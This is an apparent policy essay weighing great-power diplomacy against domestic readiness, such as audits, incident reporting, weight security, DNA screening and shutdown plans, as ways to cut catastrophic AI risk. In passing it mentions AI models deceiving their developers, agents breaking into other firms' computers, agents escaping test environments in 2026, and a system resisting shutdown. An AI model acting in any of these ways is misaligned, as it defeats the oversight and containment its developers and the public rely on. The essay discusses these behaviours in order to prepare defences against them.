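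In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which is not a promise anyone can break. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Trump had already ordered a voluntary system in June for the government to examine frontier models before their public release.

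Outside evaluation can work, but much depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the accord, each AI company picks its own evaluator, as the Gujarat factories ordinarily did.

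The evaluators also need to know what to look for. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments must be able to assess the most dangerous risks themselves, because some of that work requires classified information and a hostile state may build systems unlike anything a private company has tested.

Incident reporting helps later, by letting other companies and the government fix a problem before it happens again. A government also needs it to warn a rival through an incident channel. How much it helps depends on what counts as an incident. California's law covers loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A company whose AI agents broke into another firm's computers without hurting anyone might not have to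 report the break-in.

Evidence from data breaches suggests that reporting has a modest effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they made companies tell customers about stolen data. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

Congress may add a national rule. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but their majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

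### Protecting models, networks and public health

Model security keeps thieves from copying a dangerous system and makes it harder for the system to escape. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, and California requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased ones. Neither requirement guarantees much protection against a determined state. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) set out five levels of protection and concluded that companies could not yet reach the highest, which would be needed against the most capable state hackers. They thought companies would probably need help from government security agencies to reach it. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environments in 2026 show that containing a system is also an unsolved problem.

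Cyber defence protects everyone else if a model gets out or criminals obtain a similar one. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic because defenders have survived a similar change. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders could run them on their own systems with full access.

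This history is more reassuring about Microsoft than about a small hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that programmes by Anthropic and OpenAI to help defenders are not enough. They want governments to fund AI-assisted testing of these organisations' systems and rewards for people who report flaws.

Firms may also do too little to protect themselves because their safety depends on other firms. Jackson notes that a company has less reason to protect itself if a careless supplier can infect it anyway. One federal response is to help companies warn each other. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a House draft from June would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal year 2035, though the draft would also suspend state laws on AI development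 for three years.

Biological defence mostly targets the steps after someone has asked an AI for help. A terrorist still has to obtain materials, use special equipment and acquire laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and governments can watch for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment.

Screening DNA orders is one defence that works if people keep updating it. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Software makers then improved their programs, which caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

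But a buyer can avoid screening by going to a supplier that does not screen. The AI Action Plan recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen, which leaves out private buyers. Zelikow and colleagues judged in 2024 that the United States remained poorly prepared for biological dangers despite its experience with COVID-19.

### Emergencies and recovery

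Suppose an AI agent running in a commercial data centre begins to disrupt the local power grid. Firefighters may have clear authority to cut the electricity to a burning building, but Jackson doubts it is as clear who could cut off a data centre. The data centre may also run a hospital's records and a bank's payments, and the operator may be unable to tell which customer's system is causing the trouble. He recommends that operators build ways to isolate one customer, and that local officials settle the legal questions beforehand.

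An emergency plan for loss of control would have to specify who can order a shutdown, how engineers would find every copy of the system, and how officials would communicate if they no longer trusted their networks. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to prepare a list of options for when AI starts to improve itself substantially. Officials would need continuing access to the most advanced models to know when that has happened.

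American preparations are at an early stage. The AI Action Plan called for a stronger federal response to AI incidents. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and its report on risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed a caucus whose work will include assessing incidents quickly and advising Congress. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. China's AI+ Initiative also calls for early warning and emergency response.

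Nobody has tested any of these plans against a system that was trying to avoid shutdown. The closest evidence comes from exercises. Jackson says RAND's exercises have exposed problems in working out what to shut down and in running infrastructure without AI.

The evidence for recovery from ordinary cyberattacks is better. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Technicians went to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. A company that replaces both with AI saves money but loses the ability to recover this way.

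Money also speeds recovery. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers feared that they could not price terrorism, and the US government agreed to cover part of the largest losses. Jackson thinks AI may need a similar arrangement. Insurers could also charge less to companies that limit what their AI agents can do, so that insurance would encourage prevention as well as pay for repairs.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

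Many of these defences depend on being ready before attackers can use a new capability. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the buffer always runs out because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly, even though the best AI model at any moment is extremely expensive to build. A government that wanted to keep a certain hacking skill from criminals would first have to watch a few giant data centres, and a few years later it would have to watch people's laptops.

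Toner therefore wants governments to build defences before widely available models catch up with the best private ones. Governments can gain time by delaying the release of open models, or by testing models early enough to predict which dangerous abilities are coming.

Chinese open models trail the American frontier by about seven months, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most. They conclude that if restrictions can gain only that much time, preparing for when they fail is more urgent.

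That conclusion also exposes a problem with relying on resilience, because many defences take longer than seven months to build:

- **A software fix:** in March 2017 Microsoft released a free repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of the English health service's hospital trusts, which had not all installed it or otherwise blocked the attack.
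- **A vaccine:** scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The first people outside clinical trials in Britain received a vaccine 11 months later, which was a record.
- **A law:** New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect more than a year later.

So governments have to start preparing before the dangerous model exists, which means spending money based on a forecast. They find that hard, but it is easier when the money goes to general defences such as better patching and disease monitoring, which are worth having even if the forecast is wrong. Toner accepts that the strategy could still fail if several new threats arrived within a few years.

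Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will remain a "normal technology", developing slowly enough for society to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and soon be able to do things they judge it cannot. If that happened, a more dangerous capability might follow each new one within weeks. Slowing frontier development, which Narayanan and Kapoor are reluctant to support, would then be the main way to give society enough time to adapt.

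### Harm that cannot be undone

Recovery depends on people still being in charge afterwards, with working institutions and enough undamaged equipment to rebuild, so there would be little hope of it after a permanent loss of human control or a large nuclear war. Jackson sets such outcomes aside, and Toner says she is much less confident about adapting to AI systems that are smarter than people than about adapting to criminals who use AI. Societies learned to live with dynamite and computer viruses partly by making mistakes and correcting them, which they could not do after an irreversible mistake.

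Defenders of readiness can answer that readiness includes prevention. Government evaluators might find a dangerous system before it escapes, and secure data centres might contain it. A system that did escape would have more trouble gaining power if banks, laboratories and electricity grids were hard to break into. Jackson adds that moderate accidents could be early steps towards extreme ones, so the ability to stop moderate accidents may matter even in the worst cases.

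Domestic readiness is a good answer to a system only somewhat more capable than those of 2026. It is much weaker against superintelligence, which might get past defences in ways no human tester had imagined. The parts of readiness that help against the worst outcomes are the rules that restrain developers, and these are the parts governments most often reject for fear of falling behind a rival.

Preparations at home can make a nuclear attack less tempting, as Mazarr and Fearon argue. But no civil defence programme could make a full nuclear exchange tolerable, so preventing such a war has to come first.

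Distance offers little protection from another country's mistakes. American rules do not bind a Chinese laboratory, and an AI agent that escaped from one could reach American networks in seconds. An engineered virus could arrive by plane. In Jackson's two worst scenarios, countries, including those that gained nothing from AI, keep suffering from accidents that others caused.

He answers that containment measures work wherever an incident starts. For example, a limit on an automated system's hourly orders contains a foreign agent as well as a domestic one. This is true of many cyber incidents, but each country would still have to defend against accidents that it could have prevented more cheaply at the source.

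The same applies to terrorism, where the case for domestic readiness looks strongest. A terrorist could download a model from one country, order DNA from a second and attack a third. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could work together against such misuse. If every DNA supplier in the world screened its orders, a terrorist would have nowhere else to buy, but no country can achieve that alone.

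### Whether strict rules cost a country its position

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. This gain, roughly $56 billion a year, would be about 1 percent of current federal revenue.

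The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers far more than safety rules for frontier developers. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, many of them on topics such as deepfakes. The association's head, Matt Schruers, argued on 1 December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

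Europe offers some evidence that rules delay products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its main complaint was about privacy law. Worried about competitiveness, European governments have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. But Europe was already far behind the United States in frontier AI when the act entered into force in August 2024. It had less investment and computing power, so its position is weak evidence of how much the act has held it back.

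China is a useful comparison because it is the rival that opponents of regulation usually cite. Since August 2023 it has required companies to register many public chatbots and have them assessed before release. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the American frontier. The rules mainly cover political content and barely address catastrophic risk, but they show that a country can review AI products before release and remain competitive.

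California provides more direct evidence. Most leading American developers are based there, and the United States was still seven to nine months ahead of China after the state's safety law had been in force for most of a year. The law is mild, however, so this does not show what strict testing requirements would do.

The burden depends on the rule. Sending a report within 72 hours takes some staff time but does not slow down research. An outside audit can run alongside development. A rule that stopped a company from using a finished model for three months, even internally, could shorten a seven-month lead by almost half. Delaying only the public release would shorten it less, because distillation would also have to wait for the release.

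An accident can set an industry back more than the rules that might have prevented it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactors for construction until 2012. Weak demand and high costs had already begun to hurt the industry, so the accident was not the only cause, but it made public support much harder to win back. Jackson expects a badly handled AI incident to provoke a similar backlash.

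Fear of falling behind has already weakened some rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

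The rewritten FRONTIER Act would instead set a national minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Every large American developer would then face the same basic duties, so none could gain an advantage by ignoring them. Chinese developers would be exempt, but being exempt from reporting and audits would save them little time.

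## How much of the risk depends on great-power relations

Calling great-power stability the main way to reduce AI risk could mean that more of the risk depends on it than on anything else, or that extra effort on stability would remove more risk than the same effort elsewhere. Neither claim implies the other. For example, age is the biggest risk factor for most cancers, but doctors campaign against smoking because nobody can stop people ageing.

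Shares of a risk can also add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose that, of 100 possible AI catastrophes, 60 would happen only if the great powers were hostile to each other and 80 only if domestic safety rules were weak. At least 40 would need both conditions, so good relations or strong rules alone would prevent them. Even if 60 percent of the risk depended on great-power relations, domestic safety rules could still affect much more than the other 40 percent.

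### What the published estimates measure

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, Clare's model and the 80,000 Hours profile. Several concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That category is narrower than catastrophic AI risk, which also includes mass death from which humanity could recover.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
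|---|---|---|
| Ord | About a tenth of all existential risk over a century | How much would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight |
| Clare | About 35% by 2100 | A serious, direct conflict between great powers |
| Clare | About 10% by 2100 | A war that kills more people than the Second World War |
| Clare | 1–2% by 2100 | An existential disaster due to great-power war |
| 80,000 Hours | About one in three by 2050 | Some kind of war between great powers |
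| 80,000 Hours | 0.05–2% over the next century | An existential catastrophe directly due to war |

None of these is an estimate of how much AI risk better relations would remove.

Ord's figure is a considered guess, not the output of a model. He put total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten. A tenth of the total is about 1.7 percentage points. Ruling out great-power war would therefore cut the AI risk by about a sixth if the whole reduction came from AI, and not at all if it came from nuclear and biological weapons.

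Ord's guess is also about war, while the case for stability depends at least as much on tension that never leads to war. He asked readers to imagine knowing that the great powers would not fight. His figure includes some of the effect of tension only if the governments in this scenario also know there will be no war, since they would then have less reason to rush military AI.

Clare's 1 to 2 percent comes almost entirely from weapons that nobody has invented yet. He thinks it more likely than not that states will develop transformative new weapons this century, and he gives ranges for what might follow:

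| | Without a great-power war | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state deploys the weapons | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Chance that deploying them causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

With a 50 percent chance that states develop such weapons, a 35 percent chance of war and the midpoint of each range, the total risk is about 1.5 percent. With no chance of war, it would be about 0.7 percent. On these numbers, ruling out great-power war would remove a little over half of the risk. The rest would remain because states can also mishandle new weapons in peacetime. The ranges are so wide that this fraction could easily be wrong. AI is only one of the technologies Clare had in mind, and he called its share of the risk a key question for further work.

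His model includes only a small risk from the wrong side winning a great-power war. He estimated that if such a war happened, the winner would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently imposing its values on the world. People who want their country to lead in AI would probably put that chance much higher, since AI could make a dictatorship harder to overthrow.

80,000 Hours arrived at its range in two ways. One used a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, based on battle deaths since 1816, which implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Fifty wars in a century would then carry a risk of about 1.5 percent. The profile's author thought this too high because the model extrapolates to wars more than 100 times larger than any in the data.

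The other route starts from weapons. The author assumed that nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war each add about 0.005 percent, or 0.025 percent in total. He settled on 0.025 to 1 percent for an extinction-level war, then doubled that range to allow for wars that do lasting damage without killing everyone. AI's share of the low figure therefore rests only on the assumption that AI is as dangerous in a war as nuclear weapons.

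The range includes only catastrophes that a war causes directly. 80,000 Hours says conflict could also break down international coordination and so make it more likely that someone unintentionally deploys a catastrophically dangerous AI system. The case for stability depends heavily on this indirect effect.

The one-in-three estimate of war is also broader than the question about AI, because it covers any pair of great powers, including China and India, whose border dispute has little to do with AI. For the United States and China, 80,000 Hours cites a June 2023 forecast of a 17 percent chance of war before 2035.

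A more useful forecast would compare the chance of an AI catastrophe if the United States and China were on good terms with the chance if they were hostile. The difference might not be entirely due to relations, because a frightening AI accident could both improve relations and make developers more careful. Forecasters could avoid this problem by asking about a change in relations that had nothing to do with AI, such as a peaceful settlement over Taiwan.

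### Smaller wars

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether researchers have neglected wars other than great-power conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a smaller state. Researchers usually assume that these wars create much less catastrophic risk than great-power conflict does. The paper tests this assumption against the alternative that the two risks are within a factor of ten of each other.

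It examines whether smaller wars make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control over AI.

For great-power war, Kempkey and colleagues use two formulas. One follows a single conflict as it escalates:

risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance that this leads to direct confrontation × chance that de-escalation fails

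Kempkey and colleagues do not quantify the risk of smaller wars escalating into great-power war, so the percentages here are illustrative. Suppose 60 smaller wars are under way, close to the 61 state-based conflicts that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded in 2024. If great powers back opposing sides in 5 percent of them, 2 percent of those cases escalate each year, and de-escalation fails one time in ten, the risk of great-power war is 0.6 percent a year. If de-escalation fails one time in five, the risk doubles to 1.2 percent. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make such failures more common because autonomous weapons leave less time for diplomacy and convincing fakes make it harder for governments to trust what they see.

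The Cold War seems to count against the argument, since dozens of proxy wars never led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its proponents answer that the risk was high but that the two governments managed it, sometimes narrowly. American warning systems produced nearly three moderately serious false alarms a week between 1977 and 1984. The record is also too short to settle the question. If the risk of war were 1.2 percent a year, there would still be a 58 percent chance of avoiding one for 45 years.

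The record is worse for the United States and China. The Korean War began as a civil war and drew in both countries, whose troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953. Kempkey and colleagues treat Korea as the closest the Cold War came to a great-power war. But if China was already a great power, Korea was a smaller war that became a great-power war.

The other formula describes how smaller wars can make the whole world more dangerous:

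risk of great-power war = destabilising effect of smaller wars × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

The destabilising effect of smaller wars is expressed as a multiplier, where 1 means no effect. Kempkey and colleagues judge whether the multiplier is likely to rise but not by how much. They point to the Sahel, where military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries, and to Ukraine, where both armies test AI in combat. One Ukrainian system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the development of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones may favour defenders.

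Neither formula weakens the case for great-power stability much, because better relations would reduce several of the terms. Great powers that get along are less likely to arm opposing sides and more likely to stop a local war from spreading.

Terrorism is a bigger problem for the strong version of the claim, because much of it would continue even if Washington and Beijing got on well. Kempkey and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the severity of a successful attack. They think skills learned in war zones are highly likely to raise the success rate as AI advances. Fighters in war zones learn to use a weapon against an enemy who is trying to stop them, a skill they could not get by downloading an AI model.

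Their evidence includes a rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. The rise began before reports that cartel members had gone to Ukraine to train, so these figures do not show that the training caused it.

They judge that AI help with planning is likely to increase both the number of attempts and the success rate, but that more severe attacks are only a realistic possibility, because the practical obstacles to carrying one out remain. Overall, they find it "likely or probable" (a 55 to 75 percent chance, as British intelligence analysts use the phrase) that smaller wars increase the expected harm. Most of the attacks they document were far from catastrophic, so the case for mass deaths depends mainly on what future AI systems will be able to do.

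The argument about loss of control is the most speculative. A government losing a war might deploy an AI system before testing it properly. It might also give the system wide access because it was short of staff, and then be too disorganised to notice when the system went wrong or to stop it. But commanders may prefer systems they can predict, and the danger arises only if smaller states or armed groups obtain very capable AI.

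All these judgements concern the direction of an effect. "Highly likely" means that the authors are confident a number will rise, though it might rise very little. They do not estimate the risk from great-power conflict or its ratio to the risk from smaller wars, so they have not shown that the two are within a factor of ten. They still think the burden of argument should shift to people who assume a large gap. Their evidence is too weak to justify that shift, because a list of plausible mechanisms is compatible with a gap of any size. Existing estimates don't measure the gap either. Clare left regional wars and rogue states out of his model mainly for practical reasons, though he also believed that most of the risk came from the great powers.

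### A break-even calculation

Without a measured share, it is still possible to work out what someone would have to believe to put diplomacy first. At equal cost, diplomacy reduces AI risk more than domestic readiness if

share of risk tied to great-power relations × chance that diplomacy succeeds × cut in that share if it does > cut in total risk from readiness

The formula and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the studies above. Suppose that 60 percent of the risk is tied to great-power relations, diplomacy has a 20 percent chance of success, and success would halve the risk tied to relations. Diplomacy would then cut total risk by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 percent on average. Readiness would take priority only if it cut total risk by more than that.

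The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their starting values.

| Input | Low value | Readiness must beat | High value | Readiness must beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share tied to relations | 0.1 | 1% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Chance of success | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 15% |
| Cut if it succeeds | 0.2 | 2.4% | 0.8 | 9.6% |

The inputs are multiplied together, so halving any of them halves the result. The chance of success matters most because it is the most uncertain. Its plausible values differ by a factor of 25, compared with 8 for the share and 4 for the cut.

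The chance of success in the formula is the increase that extra effort would bring, so 2 percent may be reasonable even after a year of summits and talks. If relations have a 40 percent chance of improving anyway and more diplomacy would raise it to 42 percent, the right input is 0.02. 80,000 Hours estimates very roughly that 13,000 people in the United States already work on the most important issues in great-power conflict, so one more may add little. But few of them are likely to specialise in AI, and a small team that did might achieve more.

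The chance of success also depends on what diplomats are trying to achieve. Extra work on an incident channel might have a 60 percent chance of success but remove only 5 percent of the risk that depends on great-power relations, which would cut total risk by 1.8 percent on average. Work on a verified limit on superintelligence might have a 5 percent chance of success and remove 80 percent of that risk, for an average cut of 2.4 percent. The starting example may be too generous, because it assumes diplomacy that is both fairly likely to succeed and very effective if it does.

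The case for readiness should be examined in the same way. If a programme could affect half of the total risk, had a 60 percent chance of passing Congress and working, and would then remove a fifth of the risk it affected, its expected reduction in total risk would also be 6 percent.

An 80,000 Hours author guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. If the same is true of AI, an effort that could cut AI risk by 10 percent directly would cut the chance of conflict by at most 1 percent. AI risk would then fall by at most 1 percent, even if every AI catastrophe depended on conflict.

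Work on conflict could also reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but this would not close a tenfold gap, because in Ord's estimates all existential risks together are less than twice the AI risk. The author warns that his comparison could easily be wrong. The comparison also concerns conflict in general, and a narrow agreement about AI may be much easier to get than a lasting reduction in the chance of war.

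"Equal cost" is hard to define as well. Sending negotiators to Geneva costs far less than securing thousands of hospital networks. But China may want something in return, such as looser chip controls, which people who value the American lead would consider a serious loss.

### When protection helps and when it alarms

The break-even formula treats diplomacy and readiness as separate, though each can change how well the other works. Mazarr builds this into his strategy for the path to superintelligence, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

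- The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States learns as much as it can about Chinese AI, and gets better at detecting loss of control and tracing attacks.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind and has no reason to act out of desperation.
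- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to cripple.

He considers the last element the most important. It includes dispersing, hiding and hardening AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and preparing people and essential services to keep going through a disruption. His strategy is meant to make sabotage pointless, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of it.

The earlier bargaining example, in which the prize is worth 100 and war destroys 20 percent of it, can show when this would work. The table extends that example to include defences built by the rising state.

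| Rising state's defences | Declining state's chance of winning now | Rising state's chance of winning later | Value of attacking now | Best peaceful outcome | Declining state's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 56 | 44 | Attack |
| Only help it survive an attack | 50% | 70% | 40 | 44 | Peace |
| Also help it win a later war | 50% | 80% | 40 | 36 | Attack |

In the middle row, the defences make an attack less likely to work, so the declining state does better by accepting a deal. In the bottom row, the same defences also make the rising state stronger later. The rising state could then take 64 by force, leaving the declining state at most 36, so the declining state again has a reason to attack.

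Cold War planners faced this problem with missile defence. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. Against a full attack the shield is almost useless, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles, the shield can stop the remaining 100. A weak shield is therefore most useful to the side that attacks first.

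Soviet leaders had this worry about the missile defence plan that President Reagan announced in 1983. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, the two nearly agreed on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because they could not agree on limits to testing the system.

Civil defence aroused similar suspicion. In the 1970s some American analysts saw Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as evidence that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. A CIA study in 1978 concluded that the programme was unlikely to make Soviet leaders take greater risks, because they could not be confident that it would work.

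Most preparations for AI accidents should alarm rival countries less. Screening DNA orders or keeping manual controls on a power grid does little to help a country attack another. Cyber defence is more ambiguous, because a country that could survive retaliation against its own networks would risk less by attacking first. The United States could ease that worry by quickly publishing fixes for flaws in widely used software, which would protect Chinese hospitals as well as American ones.

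Hiding AI facilities is the part of Mazarr's strategy most likely to backfire. It would make a preventive attack harder, but it would also stop China from seeing what the United States was building, which works against his call for reassurance. A future agreement to limit AI would be harder to verify if inspectors did not know where the chips were. Building backup data centres in the open would offer some of the same protection without these problems.

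These effects are large enough to influence which defences a government should build first. In the break-even calculation's starting example, a readiness programme that calmed China and raised the chance of diplomatic success from 20 to 25 percent would remove another 1.5 percent of total risk. A programme that looked like preparation for an attack and lowered the chance to 15 percent would add 1.5 percent. If it otherwise cut risk by 6 percent, it would lose a quarter of its benefit.

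### Whether stability could raise the risk

Friendlier governments tend to trade more, including in technology they may later regret selling. In 1972, during détente, the United States let the Soviet Union buy 164 American machines for grinding miniature ball bearings. Critics later said the machines had helped make Soviet missiles more accurate, though how much difference they made is disputed.

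A thaw with China could lead to looser chip controls and more scientific exchange, which would shorten the American lead. In the race models, a shorter lead makes developers take less care unless enmity falls by at least the same proportion. The models also predict that a modest advance in safety can make states on good terms less restrained, because they respond to the lower risk by taking more chances (risk compensation).

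Good relations can also make it harder to fund emergency preparedness. Sweden spent the Cold War preparing its whole society for a Soviet attack, with shelters, stockpiles and reserve hospitals. As the threat faded, Sweden stopped most of this planning and ran down its emergency medical stores. It resumed planning in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, but had not rebuilt the medical stores when COVID-19 arrived. A country could make the same mistake with AI if it treated cyber defence and disease monitoring mainly as protection against China and cut them once relations improved.

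These side effects probably would not offset a large diplomatic success. In the starting example, success would remove 30 percent of total risk, so the risks unrelated to great-power relations would have to grow by three-quarters to offset it. But if only a tenth of the risk depended on those relations, success would remove 5 percent of the total, and a rise of about 6 percent in the other risks would offset it.

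Governments can reduce the danger of complacency by writing readiness into law, with long-term budgets and security standards based on threats that would remain after tensions ease, such as criminals and accidents. Those laws may be easiest to pass before relations improve, while rivalry with China still helps win votes for the spending.
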